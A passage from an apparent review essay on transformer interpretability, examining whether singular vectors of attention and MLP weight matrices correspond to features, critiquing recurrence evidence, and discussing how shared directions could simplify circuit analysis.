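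That estimate depends on human judgement. The researchers labelled 40 singular vectors from the input matrix of each MLP by hand, 960 in all. They accepted a vector if roughly 70 to 80% of its top words fitted one theme, and rejected lists that clearly mixed several. They then had GPT-3 propose a theme for the first 30 vectors of each MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to check its answer. This method also rated about 70 to 80% of the vectors readable, although the researchers warned that GPT-3 tended to invent themes. In the hand labelling, the first vector was usually unreadable and later ones became gradually less readable, but GPT-3's labels showed no such pattern.

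Neither count covered attention heads, for which the evidence consists of selected examples. The method also worked much less well on QK matrices.

The researchers applied the method to random matrices as a control and found no themes. The unembedding matrix therefore doesn't make every vector look meaningful. But the control can't show that singular vectors are special among the directions a head writes along. If a head mostly writes about places, a random mixture of its write directions might also produce a list of place names. A better control would compare singular vectors with random directions in the same head's 64-dimensional write space.

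The researchers also subtracted a single component, σ_k u_k v_k^T, from an OV matrix. Removing a component associated with fire lowered the probability of "fire" after a prompt that called for it much more than removing other components did. Removing the component associated with ice raised that probability. Such effects are close to automatic, since a component that writes along a direction with a high score for "fire" adds directly to that word's logit. They don't show that any later head reads the direction. Removing one component also rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because the model spread its processing across many heads and MLPs.

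The word lists that most clearly repeated across heads were uninteresting. In almost every case, the first singular vector had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. This might be strict recurrence, but it could easily reflect a direction along which the residual stream varies a lot, and the researchers did not report cosines between heads.

They built a search tool that could find related vectors elsewhere. It converts some words into a vector and lists every singular vector whose cosine similarity to it is above 0.15. However, two vectors that match the same query this weakly can point in almost any direction relative to each other.

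Even closely matching word lists, such as two lists about fire, are weak evidence that two heads' singular vectors point in the same direction. When the researchers used a singular vector's own top words as the query, the query's cosine with that vector was only about 0.5, so the words accounted for about a quarter of the vector's squared length. Two vectors could both have a cosine of 0.5 with the same query and still have a cosine of −0.5 with each other.

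### Images, concepts and MLPs

Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) later also looked for meaning in singular vectors, in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They decomposed the QK matrices of 16 image models, in which each token represents a patch of an image. They treat the two singular vectors of a component as a pair of features, one for the attending patch and one for the patch it attends to. They interpret each pair by finding the images that produce the highest attention score along it. In one component, animal faces attend to eyes, noses and mouths. In another, a fish or other held object attends to the person holding it.

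Pan and colleagues argue that singular vectors are natural candidates for features because they do not depend on the basis of the queries and keys. This is a good reason to prefer them to the rows of W_Q, but not to the eigenvectors of the QK matrix, which have the same property. The researchers judged the singular vectors' meaning from images and did not test whether changing a direction changes what the model does.

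They also found that the two vectors in a pair tend to be similar in early layers and less so in later ones, though this varies considerably between models. A search that compares all read directions could therefore find many matches between the query and key sides of a single head, which are not evidence of recurrence across heads.

*From Weights to Concepts* expresses each OV singular vector in CLIP as a weighted sum of a few concepts, rather than matching it to the nearest concept in a list. If a vector represents "a red apple" and the list contains only "red" and "apple", a nearest-concept search returns only one of them. With the weighted sum, the first vector of one head in a late layer becomes a combination of "pink red", "red telephone", "scarlet reds" and similar phrases, while another head's first vector is about winter.

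These explanations are easier to read, but the method encourages this by scoring candidate concepts higher when they resemble those already chosen. A coherent list is therefore weaker evidence of a coherent vector than it appears.

*From Weights to Concepts* also includes edits to the CLIP model, whose last four layers have 4,096 OV singular vectors. In one experiment, a language model rated from 1 to 5 how strongly each vector's explanation related to backgrounds or locations. The researchers then set the singular values of all vectors rated 3 or higher to zero, so that a bird classifier would rely less on the scenery. According to the paper, edits of this kind improve performance without retraining. This is evidence that the group of vectors carries information about backgrounds, but not that each vector represents only backgrounds. The edit would also work if the vectors mixed background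 with something the task didn't need.

For MLPs, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes units made of a "detector", a singular vector that responds to an input pattern, and an "effector", which determines the effect on the output. It measures how much each unit contributes directly to the predictions of GPT-2 models. A large contribution shows that a unit is important, but the unit could still be a mixture of two important features.

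### Why would training align a singular vector with a feature?

None of this work explains why singular vectors should be features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) offers an explanation based on a toy model in which both the features and the singular vectors are visible.

The toy model has N features, each with its own direction w_i in a D-dimensional space. Each feature is active in an input with some probability, and an active feature has a random strength f_i between 0 and 1. A token is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by its strength. The model learns the directions w_i as it is trained to recover all the strengths from the token. Twenty features can't all be perpendicular in 10 dimensions, so the model arranges them in ten pairs. The two features in a pair point in opposite directions, and the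 pairs are perpendicular to one another. This arrangement is isotropic, which means the features spread equally over all directions.

Franco and colleagues then add an attention head, which computes a score r^T W_QK s for an attending token r and an attended token s. In the simplest case, they train it to attend when r contains w_0 and s contains w_1. The trained W_QK has one large singular value, whose left singular vector is aligned with w_0 and whose right singular vector is aligned with w_1.

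The argument for why this happens has four steps:

1. The score w_0^T W_QK w_1 has to be large, so training turns the vector W_QK w_1 towards w_0.
2. The score for any other feature in the attending token has to be small, so W_QK w_1 does not turn towards the other features.
3. The same reasoning on the other side turns W_QK^T w_0 towards w_1.
4. Applying W_QK to w_1 and then W_QK^T to the result therefore returns approximately a multiple of w_1. That is the defining property of a right singular vector. By the same argument, w_0 is approximately a left singular vector.

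Theorem 1 in the paper gives the exact result when the features are fixed and only the head learns. Let the columns of X be the features that can appear in the attending token, and the columns of Y those that can appear in the attended token. The head should respond to x_1 in the first together with y_1 in the second. Define

Σ_X = X X^T and Σ_Y = Y Y^T

These matrices record how crowded each direction is with features. At the unique minimum of the training loss,

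W_QK = α (Σ_X^-1 x_1) (Σ_Y^-1 y_1)^T

where α is a positive constant. The matrix has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to Σ_X^-1 x_1 and Σ_Y^-1 y_1. In the isotropic case, Σ_X and Σ_Y are multiples of the identity matrix, so the singular vectors align exactly with x_1 and y_1.

Multiplying by Σ_X^-1, a form of whitening, turns the singular vector away from directions where many other features lie and would interfere with the score. This weakens the head's response to x_1 somewhat, but it also reduces the head's response to other features.

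The theorem assumes part of its conclusion. Ideally the QK matrix would give a score of 1 to the pair x_1 and y_1 and exactly 0 to every other pair. But if x_1 or y_1 is a combination of the other features on its side, as is usual when there are more features than dimensions, no matrix can do this. Franco and colleagues therefore define the target attention using a "teacher" matrix, which already has rank one and contains the whitened features. They prove that a trained head must recover this teacher exactly. The teacher is a reasonable choice because it is also the least-squares solution to the ideal requirement. In the simulations, the target depends directly on which features are present, and the alignment still appears.

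### Several features in one head

Several features can align with singular vectors only if the features are nearly perpendicular to each other, because singular vectors on the same side are always perpendicular. In the toy model, once Franco and colleagues add the head, training makes w_0 and w_1 perpendicular to each other and to all the other features, which are packed into the remaining eight dimensions.

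Reconstruction favors perpendicular features because overlap makes their strengths harder to recover. Theorem 3 applies to a head that has already aligned with one pair of features, and it assumes a penalty for overlap between that pair and a second. If some perpendicular arrangement meets the attention target as well as any other, every optimal arrangement is perpendicular.

The larger version has 100 features in 50 dimensions. The head has to respond to 20 pairs of features, with target scores ranging from 26 down to 7. All 40 features in these pairs align with singular vectors, and the singular values follow the order of the target scores. Franco and colleagues also tracked the alignment during training in a smaller run with four pairs, and found that the most important pairs aligned first. The first left singular vector aligned after about 1,500 training steps. The second aligned by about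 step 4,000, and the corresponding feature then shifted abruptly.

This mechanism is harder to apply to a full transformer, which has many heads and no explicit term in its training loss for reconstructing features. If every head in GPT-2 small needed 64 perpendicular features on its query side, the heads together would need twelve times as many directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Heads would then have to share features, or the features used by different heads would have to overlap. The toy model has only one head, which leaves open how several heads would divide the features among themselves.

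Real features are also far from isotropic. Theorem 2 extends the result to small departures from isotropy, measured by how much more crowded the most extreme direction is than the average. If this excess is the same on both sides, the bound constrains the angle only when the excess is below about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated the excess for GPT-2 using sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. They used the dictionary entries as stand-ins for features and found an excess of 10 to 55, depending on the layer, so the theorem gives no guarantee for GPT-2.

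A test beyond the theorem's range stretched the toy model's features along one random direction, by amounts comparable to those in GPT-2, and trained only the head. The average cosine between a feature and its closest singular vector stayed above 0.75, even near the largest stretches. But with only ten dimensions and ten singular vectors, a random direction would already have a cosine of about 0.61 with the closest one. The test also stretched the features along only one direction, whereas GPT-2's features could be crowded along many.

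The researchers also found alignment in further runs with rotary position embeddings, where they decomposed the QK matrix for distance zero. Features whose importance did not depend on position ended up in the dimensions that rotate slowly, which change least with distance.

### Tests in Pythia and GPT-2

We can compare a real model's singular vectors with its features directly only if we already know the features. Franco and colleagues instead test whether only a few of the 64 terms in the attention score are large, as they should be if singular vectors align with features and only a few features cause a head to attend to a token. They measure this with S, the square of the terms' average size divided by the average of their squares. S is 1 if all terms are the same size and 1/64 if only one is nonzero.

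They tested Pythia-160m on one IOI sentence, using 12 heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. The average S fell during training, much as it did in the toy model, although some heads remained less sparse than others. By the end, one to four singular vectors typically accounted for a head's relative attention. The largest terms often came from some of the smallest singular values. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed the fall in S, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the sparsity.

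For GPT-2, they used 128 IOI sentences and counted the fewest terms whose sum reaches the relative attention. This count was usually small, but it can be small even when many terms matter. If a head had terms of 5, 4, 3, −4 and −5, the relative attention would be their sum, 3. The first term alone exceeds 3, so the count would be 1, even though S would be 0.97, almost as far from sparse as possible. The Pythia result is stronger because it uses S and includes the rotation control.

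The rotation control is also limited, because rotating the singular vectors changes the QK matrix and therefore the attention scores. A stricter control would keep the matrix and change only its decomposition into terms. For example, one can mix the vectors √σ_k u_k among themselves with any rotation and mix the vectors √σ_k v_k with the same rotation, and the 64 new terms will still sum to the original matrix. If the scores were sparse in the singular vectors but not in these alternatives, that would be good evidence that the singular vectors are special.

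Even then, sparsity would not prove that a singular vector is a feature. Suppose one singular vector responds to both people's names and place names. On a sentence about John and Mary, it would produce one large term, just as a vector for people's names alone would. Sparsity is expected if singular vectors align with features, but a vector that mixes features can produce it too, particularly when all the sentences come from one task.

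### One feature can give two heads different vectors

Theorem 1 has a consequence for recurrence that Franco and colleagues do not draw, so what follows is an inference from their result. Suppose two heads in different layers both respond to feature x in the attending token. If Σ_A and Σ_B describe the features present in the two layers, the heads' singular vectors are proportional to

Σ_A^-1 x and Σ_B^-1 x

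When two heads use the same feature, their singular vectors for it generally coincide only if the features the heads read have the same covariance structure. An exception is a feature perpendicular to all others in both layers, which keeps its direction however the others are arranged. The residual stream changes from layer to layer as heads and MLPs add to it, so the singular vectors may differ even if the feature is the same.

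A two-dimensional example shows how large the difference can be. Let e1 and e2 be perpendicular directions of length one. Both layers contain the feature x = (e1 + e2)/√2 and another feature, (e1 − e2)/√2. The first layer also contains two features along e1 and −e1, while the second layer has two along e2 and −e2 instead. Adding up the contributions gives

Σ_A = diag(3, 1) and Σ_B = diag(1, 3)

The first head's singular vector is therefore proportional to (1, 3), and the second head's to (3, 1). Each has a cosine of 0.89 with x, but their cosine with each other is only 0.6, an angle of 53 degrees. Each vector tilts away from the direction that is crowded in its head's layer, which is e1 for the first head and e2 for the second. A search for near-identical vectors would not match the two heads, although both detect x.

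The same reasoning applies to communication between heads. A head that produces x would write along x itself, while a later head that detects x would read along the whitened direction. In the example, the write direction would have a cosine of 0.89 with either reader's direction. We should therefore expect some mismatch between write and read directions even if two heads communicate through a single feature.

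So heads may share features even if their singular vectors don't recur. A fair comparison may first have to correct for the whitening in each layer. Multiplying each singular vector by its own layer's Σ reverses the effect. In the example, both (1, 3) and (3, 1) become (3, 3), which points along x. Franco and colleagues found that this correction can significantly improve alignment in the toy model. The more common kind of whitening, which rescales each layer's activations to have equal variance in all directions, only partly reverses the effect. It would raise the cosine in the example from 0.6 to 0.87.

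The correction is simple for a head that detects one pair of features, but the order of operations matters if the head detects several. Extending the formula to several pairs suggests first multiplying the whole QK matrix by Σ_X on the left and Σ_Y on the right, then decomposing the product. The features the head uses should then appear as the singular vectors if they are perpendicular and differ in importance.

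Applying this to GPT-2 raises two problems. First, Σ describes the features, which are unknown. One can substitute the covariance of the activations, but it is proportional to Σ only if all features occur equally often and independently, as they do in the theorem. Second, multiplying by a covariance matrix pulls all vectors towards the directions with the most variance. If the same ten directions account for half the variance in both layers, in equal shares, the correction raises the typical cosine between two random vectors from 0.036 to about 0.31. The null model needs the same correction, or the search will find recurrence even between unrelated vectors.

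Two heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so whitening can't separate their vectors. If shared features are common, vectors should therefore match more closely within a layer than between distant layers. However, heads in the same layer could also match because they share inputs, even if they don't use the same feature.

Theorem 1 also seems at odds with the finding of Staats and colleagues that the strongest singular vectors of query and key matrices in Pythia and Llama overlap with the main axes of the activations. If heads give less weight to crowded directions, we would expect their singular vectors to avoid the axes with the most variance. Both results could be correct, because the overlap measure doesn't include how much variance each axis has. Measuring the variance along the overlapping axes would be an easy way to test whether whitening happens in real heads at all.

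Franco and colleagues write that some singular vectors are nearly identical across multiple heads, and identify these with the "control signals" that Franco and Crovella had linked to attention sinks. This is recurrence in the strict sense, but it may involve only constant directions that carry no information about the text.

### More features than directions

The main objection to treating singular vectors as features is that there are too few of them. A head in GPT-2 small has at most 64 on each side, all perpendicular to each other. Models may represent many more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. The sparse autoencoders that Franco and colleagues used for GPT-2 have 24,576 dictionary entries for a 768-dimensional stream. Researchers choose an autoencoder's size, so this number roughly indicates the scale they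 have in mind, not how many features the model has.

A head doesn't need a direction for every feature in the model, only for those that affect its attention. Franco and colleagues take the small number of terms in their sparsity tests as a sign that each head uses a limited number of features. But these tests count only the features active for one pair of tokens in one task. A head could use two singular vectors on IOI sentences and different ones on code, and it might respond to hundreds of features over all text.

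Franco and colleagues also tested what happens when a head has more features than it can represent separately. They limited the toy head to 5 dimensions and required it to respond to between 5 and 10 pairs of features. The most important pairs each kept their own singular vector, while the least important ones shared the weakest vector. A larger version, with 10 dimensions and up to 20 pairs, behaved similarly. They conclude that most singular vectors would still correspond to single features.

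Most of the singular vectors are features, but most features have no vector of their own. With ten pairs and five singular vectors, for example, if four vectors have one pair each, the other six pairs share the fifth. The experiment also stops at twice the head's capacity, and the paper describes it as preliminary.

The toy experiments with several pairs also gave each pair a different target score, and these differences in importance separate the singular values. If two pairs of perpendicular features were equally important, their singular values would be equal and the decomposition would not determine the singular vectors uniquely. The singular vectors would then not need to be features, even though the head has enough room for both pairs.

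Some heads might be unable to use a separate singular vector for each feature. A duplicate token head has to detect when two tokens are the same, for any of about 50,000 possible tokens. The simplest QK matrix that does this is the sum of x_i x_i^T over all tokens i, where x_i is the direction that identifies token i. The singular vectors of that sum are the principal axes of all the x_i, so each one mixes thousands of tokens. A real head can keep only 64 of these axes, but they would still be mixtures. This fits Franco and Crovella's finding that the duplicate token head 3.0 uses many components at once.

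For such a head, the 64-dimensional space as a whole may be a more meaningful unit than any vector in it. Franco and colleagues allow for a weaker version of this, in which a feature occupies a subspace spanned by a few singular vectors. They also acknowledge that some singular vectors in real models may align with directions that many features share, which wouldn't distinguish one feature from another. Such vectors could recur in many heads without being features.

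### Telling a feature from a mixture

If removing a component lowers performance, the model depends on that component. This test can't distinguish a feature from a mixture of features, because removing a mixture also removes the features it contains. A better test changes one property of the input at a time and compares the effect with the effect of changing only the singular component.

In the earlier example, a head reads two features, f1 and f2, with a cosine of 0.5, and sends them to perpendicular outputs g1 and g2. Its first singular vector points along f1 + f2. If two sentences differ only in whether f1 is present, switching between them changes the head's output by 1 along g1 and, because f1 partly overlaps with f2, by 0.5 along g2. If a researcher instead patches only the value along the singular vector from one sentence into the other, the output changes by 0.75 along both, which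 is too little along g1 and too much along g2. Patching along f1 itself reproduces the real change exactly.

In practice the researcher doesn't know f1 but can search for it, because the patch can use any direction in the plane of two singular vectors. For each property, the researcher varies the angle to find the direction that best reproduces the effect of changing that property. If the best directions coincide with the singular vectors, this supports the claim that the singular vectors are features. In the example, the best directions would instead lie 30 degrees to either side of the first singular vector. Because of the subspace illusion, the researcher should also check that the value along the chosen direction changes with the property in unedited sentences.

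The test needs sentence pairs for more than one property, as the masks that Ahmad and colleagues trained show. During training, their method feeds each singular component a blend of activations from an original sentence and a slightly altered one, and the mask keeps the components for which the original value matters. The two sentences differ only in a small change that alters the correct answer, so the mask identifies components that carry this difference but not what else they carry. A component that tracked both the gender of a name and its position in the sentence could receive a high weight in the pronoun task and look like a pure gender feature.

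The same approach could show whether two heads share a feature when their singular vectors differ. Each head's corrected vector gives an estimate of x. If the estimates agree, the researcher can change the residual stream along their common direction before each head and see whether both heads respond as they do when the property changes. As a control, the researcher would make equally large changes along each head's uncorrected singular vector. If the corrected direction reproduced the natural response in both heads and the uncorrected vectors did not, the heads would share a feature that comparing their singular vectors directly had missed.

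## What would shared directions change in circuit analysis?

Circuit analysts usually describe a circuit as a list of edges from earlier heads to later ones. GPT-2 small has 28,512 possible edges, one for each composition matrix. If many heads write and read along common directions, a table of heads against directions can describe the same circuit more briefly. The table has a column for each direction, and each head has four entries in that column, one for how strongly it writes along the direction and three for how strongly it reads along it on the query, key and value sides. If every pair of communicating heads used its own direction, the list would be hard to improve on, because knowing one edge would not help to predict another.

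### Nine facts and twenty edges

Suppose five heads write along a direction f, and four heads in later layers read along it. Every writer can affect every reader, so the weights contain 5 × 4 = 20 edges. All 20 follow from nine facts, one for each head that writes or reads along f.

If writer i writes along the shared direction f with strength a_i and reader j reads along it with strength b_j, the edge between them has strength a_i b_j. For example, with writers of strength 4, 3, 2, 2 and 1 and readers of strength 3, 2, 1 and 1, the strongest writer's edges have strengths 12, 8, 4 and 4, and the next writer's have 9, 6, 3 and 3. The ratio between the two writers' edge strengths is 4 to 3 for every reader. So if all 20 edges run through one direction, the 5-by-4 matrix of their strengths must have rank one. A researcher can check this from the edge strengths alone.

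The nine heads can pass this test without all sharing a direction. Suppose every writer writes along (f + g)/√2, where g is perpendicular to f, and two of the readers read along f while the other two read along g. Every edge then has strength a_i b_j/√2, so the matrix still has rank one even though the readers use two perpendicular directions.

A table of which heads write to and read from each direction saves effort only if several heads share each direction. A direction with one writer and one reader takes two entries to describe one edge, and even two writers and two readers take four entries for four edges. In GPT-2 small, each column has 4 × 144 = 576 entries, so a full table is shorter than the list of possible edges only if it has 49 columns or fewer. A table with a column for each of 768 perpendicular directions would have 442,368 entries. The table is therefore useful only if a few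 directions carry most of the communication, or if most entries are close to zero.

Exact zeros are unlikely. Franco and Crovella report that the great majority of earlier heads write something into a later head's query or key space. Filling in the table therefore requires a threshold, which has to come from a null model.

### Which edges are active on a prompt?

The weights show which edges are possible, but whether an edge matters on a given prompt depends on where the heads attend. The amount that head i adds along f to token t is

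c_i(t) = sum over s of α_i(t, s) f · (W_OV,i x_s)

where x_s is the vector the head receives for token s, and α_i(t, s) is the proportion of its attention that goes from t to s. A head with a strong writing entry for f adds nothing if the tokens it attends to contain nothing along its own read directions.

The readers also have conditions. A head that reads f on the query side needs another token that matches on the key side, and a head that reads f as a value has to attend to the token that carries it. If two of the five writers add 3 and 1 along f to some token, the other three add nothing, and only one of the four readers meets its condition, then two of the 20 edges are active. On another prompt, two writers might add 2 and −2. Each edge would look active on its own, but the readers receive only the sum, which is zero. MLPs and token embeddings can also write along f, so they need rows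 in the table too.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, combine weights and activity in one score. They split weight matrices into components that each read along one direction v and write along another direction u, and they score the connection from component 1 to component 2 as

average of [g_2(t) e_1(t)] × (u_1 · v_2)

Here e_1(t) is the amount that component 1 writes at token t, and g_2(t) is 1 if component 2 is active there and 0 otherwise. Two components score zero if they never act on the same token, even if they align perfectly.

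The average can also hide a real connection. If a component writes +1 for one order of the names and −1 for the other, and the later component is active in both cases, the score is zero over a balanced set of sentences. This could happen to the inhibition signal in the IOI circuit, whose sign determines which name to avoid, unless the decomposition gave each sign its own component.

### Removing a head and removing a direction

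In the example, removing f from one writer's output cuts four of the 20 edges, removing it from one reader's input cuts five, and removing it from the residual stream after the last writer cuts all 20. A large drop in performance after this global removal shows that something downstream needs f, but not that the heads in the proposed circuit do. A local removal, from one reader's input, tests only that reader.

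Removing heads one at a time has the opposite weakness. Suppose each of the five writers adds 2 along f, and a reader works normally as long as the total is at least 4. Removing any one writer leaves 8, so the reader still works and all five heads look unimportant, even though the reader fails when f itself is removed.

Wang and colleagues found several heads in the IOI circuit that contribute little until researchers disable the main name movers, and then take over their role. They called these heads backup name movers. Franco and Crovella say that tracing circuits in unedited runs of the model avoids this kind of self-repair, among other problems.

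If a main head and its backup read the same directions, this explains why the backup can do the job. It doesn't explain why the backup waits, because removing the main head leaves those directions unchanged. There are at least three ways in which the removal could have an effect:

- The backup might also read the direction along which the main head writes, and that signal might suppress it. The table would then show a suppressive reading entry for the backup in a column where the main head has a writing entry. A researcher could use this to predict which heads will act as backups before removing anything.
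- A third head might partly erase the signal, by reading along f and writing back minus half of what it finds. Removing a writer that adds 2 would then lower the total by only 1.
- Layer normalisation can compensate without any dedicated head. If the removed output made up 36% of the residual vector's squared length and was perpendicular to the rest, what remains is 0.8 times as long. After normalisation, everything else in the vector is 1.25 times as large as before.

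If a main head and its backup both write along the same direction, removing that direction disables both. If this changes the model's output a lot, while removing either head alone has little effect, the direction is probably a better unit for describing the circuit than the individual heads.

### How many signals can share a few dimensions?

Sharing also creates interference. Suppose a head reads one signal from a token's vector, which also contains n other signals of strength 1 along random directions in an m-dimensional space. The head picks up a little of each of the others, and the total error is typically about √(n/m). With ten other signals, the error is 0.11 if they are spread over all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, but 0.58 if they are confined to 30. The three-dimensional inhibition channel, which starts to fail at around nine or ten objects, may be an example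 of this interference.

Each token has its own residual vector, so the same direction can carry different signals at different tokens without interference. Signals interfere when they are on the same token, or when a head averages over several tokens. When many signals share a space, a later component's response to an earlier one's output could just be interference, so researchers have to check whether the response changes what the later component does.

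### Components that span several heads

Some newer methods look for shared units directly. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model. Its method, VPD, expresses each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each with one input direction and one output direction. This resembles singular value decomposition, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

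Training favours subcomponents of which only a few are needed on any input. Removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should change the model's output very little. An adversarial search looks for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and training then reduces that change.

VPD treats the query weights of all heads in a layer as one matrix, so each query subcomponent has a single read direction in the residual stream and a separate output for each head. If its output is large in several heads, those heads all read along the same direction. In layer 1, Bushnaq and colleagues found 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use. Most had some weight in every head, and none was confined to a single head.

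A subcomponent's weight in a head doesn't prove that it matters there, so the researchers also removed subcomponents. Removing query subcomponent 316 greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no distinguishable effect on this behaviour. An edge list would show several heads that attend to the previous token, whereas VPD attributes the behaviour mainly to one pair, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329.

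The same heads' value-side read spaces overlapped about as much as those of random matrices, or slightly less. Their write spaces overlapped about as much as random ones, or slightly more. Both comparisons give more weight to directions along which the data vary. So the heads seem to share a rule for where to attend but read different information from those positions.

This is some of the best evidence for shared read directions, but it covers heads within one layer, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not study how subcomponents interact across attention layers. VPD decomposes each matrix separately, so a direction that recurred in ten layers would appear as ten subcomponents, and someone would still have to compare their read directions. The researchers group subcomponents from different matrices by whether they matter on the same tokens, not by whether their directions agree.

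The decomposition is also less robust than the researchers would like. They measure the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. When an adversary chose which supposedly unnecessary subcomponents to remove, the divergence was 0.83 if it had about 20 steps to choose them and 40.2 if it had 320. Some of these subcomponents clearly matter in combination.

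Cao and colleagues aim to make such decompositions work in larger models. They tie each component to one feature in the residual stream, and train the components to reproduce the matrix's output instead of relying on the model's final predictions. To test the components, they gave a language model five examples, four that activated one component and one that activated another, and asked it to find the odd one out. On one MLP matrix of Gemma-2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their components and 20% with VPD's, which is the rate for guessing. The comparison covers only one matrix and was made by the developers of the rival method, but it suggests that VPD's success on a small model may not carry over to larger ones.

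They also applied their method to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. A component of the duplicate token head 3.0 and one of the induction head 5.5 both feed the inhibition mechanism in head 8.6. These two writers and one reader could start a column in the table. However, as with high composition scores, feeding the same head doesn't show that the two write directions are close.

### Feature, general-purpose signal or by-product?

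VPD's subcomponents illustrate three kinds of shared direction that have quite different consequences for a circuit.

**Meaningful features.** Key subcomponent 218 responds to the word "it", and query subcomponent 308 responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". They interact mainly in two heads of layer 1, where they make the heads attend from the verb back to "it", sometimes across a sentence boundary. A direction like this can be named in the table, and the name should apply in any task where the word matters. Removing the direction should harm those tasks and leave others mostly intact.

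**General-purpose signals.** Some query subcomponents are active mainly on the tokens just after the first one, and some key subcomponents matter mainly on the first few tokens. The inhibition channel, which carries a position, is also general-purpose. Such a direction should appear in the circuits of many tasks, but what it refers to depends on the prompt. "First" might mean the first name in one task and the first item of a shopping list in another. We could reuse our account of how the heads pass on the signal, but we would need a new explanation of why the answer is right. Removing the direction would also damage many unrelated tasks, so we learn little about one task's circuit from a large effect on that task.

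Some shared directions may be constant by-products of scale or normalisation, such as those associated with massive activations. A constant direction connects every head that writes along it with every head that reads along it, so 100 writers in early layers and 40 readers in later ones would add 4,000 edges that carry no message. If the value along a direction is always between 99 and 101, only the variation around 100 can carry information. Researchers should therefore subtract the average before tracing, in addition to applying the controls for artefacts.

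Subtracting the constant from the trace is safer than deleting it from the running model, because a head may depend on it. Query subcomponent 316 matters on 96.7% of tokens and key subcomponent 329 on 99.8%, so both probably respond to something that is nearly always present. Because the model uses rotary position embeddings, the constant parts q and k of a head's query and key contribute q^T R_t k to the attention score, where R_t is the rotation for distance t. This term depends only on the distance, so it could make a head prefer recent tokens regardless of the text. This explanation is an inference from the reported numbers. Subtracting the constant would remove a meaningless edge between heads, but it would also remove the reason these heads attend where they do.

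Two experiments help to distinguish features, positional signals and by-products. Replacing a word without moving it should change a feature but not a positional signal, while moving the word should change a positional signal but not a feature. A by-product hardly changes in either experiment.

### Dictionaries and feature interactions

*Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments with sparse autoencoders trained on the value vectors of attention heads in an 18-layer transformer. One autoencoder was trained on layer 4, one on layer 10, and a third on both layers together. For the same reconstruction error, the joint autoencoder needed roughly half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

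That saving is as large as complete sharing would produce. If both layers always used the same features at the same time, two separate dictionaries would list each active feature twice and a joint one would list it once. But the size of the saving depends on how one combines the separate dictionaries' errors. Jermyn and colleagues added the two normalised errors and divided by √2. If normalised error means squared error divided by variance, as it often does, two equal errors should combine to the same value, and dividing by √2 instead of 2 makes the separate dictionaries' error look 41% larger than it is.

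The result also doesn't show that the heads share directions in the residual stream. An entry in the joint dictionary has a separate part for each head's value vector. If one head reads along f, another reads along a perpendicular direction g, and the two signals always occur together, a single entry can represent both. The researchers chose layers 4 and 10 because those layers contain the clearest induction heads, so other pairs of layers may share less.

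Within one layer, Jermyn and colleagues compared features that each had to use a single head with features that several heads could move together. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error. This supports the idea that heads divide up shared jobs. An edge list would split each of these jobs into separate edges for each head.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain where heads attend through interactions between features, and add these interactions to attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another on a prompt. An attention score is linear in each token's vector, which makes this kind of explanation possible. If the attending token is a sum of features f_i with strengths a_i, and the attended token a sum of features f_j with strengths b_j, the score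 is

sum over i, j of a_i b_j (f_i^T W_QK f_j)

Only W_QK differs between heads in the same layer, so one can put the same list of features through every head and compare the results in a table of heads against feature pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also splits attention scores into contributions from features, but it locates each feature in a small subspace of a head's queries and keys. Its method can measure how much of the score the identified features leave unexplained.

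The number of features in a dictionary can affect how much sharing a researcher finds. If a large dictionary splits one feature into ten narrow ones, a column with 20 heads may become ten columns with a few heads each. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder, which are dictionaries that approximate MLP layers. The number of features the transcoders used grew roughly in line with the number available. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents whether it had half or four times its usual capacity, so its count of shared units should depend less on the capacity the researcher chooses.

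### A workspace that many components use

The most extensive measurements of how widely a model uses particular directions come from Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) borrows the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it means a store of information that many specialised processes can read. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream affects the final layer at the same and later tokens, averaged over 1,000 prompts. If J is the resulting matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the rows of

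W_U J

are the J-lens vectors. Each belongs to one word or word piece, and it points in the direction that most increases the model's tendency to say that word, now or later.

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and together they may span the whole residual stream. If they do, every head reads from "the shared subspace", so counting the heads that read from it would be pointless. The researchers instead define the J-space as all combinations of a few J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and measure how strongly components connect to such directions compared with others.

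For MLPs, they took 12,000 feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, in six equal groups that differed in how closely they aligned with the J-space. They then found the direction closest to each neuron's input weights. If alignment made no difference, each group would contain the closest direction for a sixth of the neurons. In the early workspace layers, which begin about a third of the way through the model, the most aligned group contained the closest direction for up to 42% of neurons, and the least aligned group for 6%.

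For attention, they passed each direction through the weights of every head in the adjacent layer and measured how much the resulting lengths varied between heads. J-lens vectors scored far above random directions for value and output weights, and above them by a smaller margin for query and key weights. A high score means that some heads carry the direction much more strongly than others, but it doesn't give the number of heads that read or write along it, which a column of the table would need. The scores are consistent with VPD's finding that heads share query and key directions more than value directions, because a direction that only a few heads carry can score highly.

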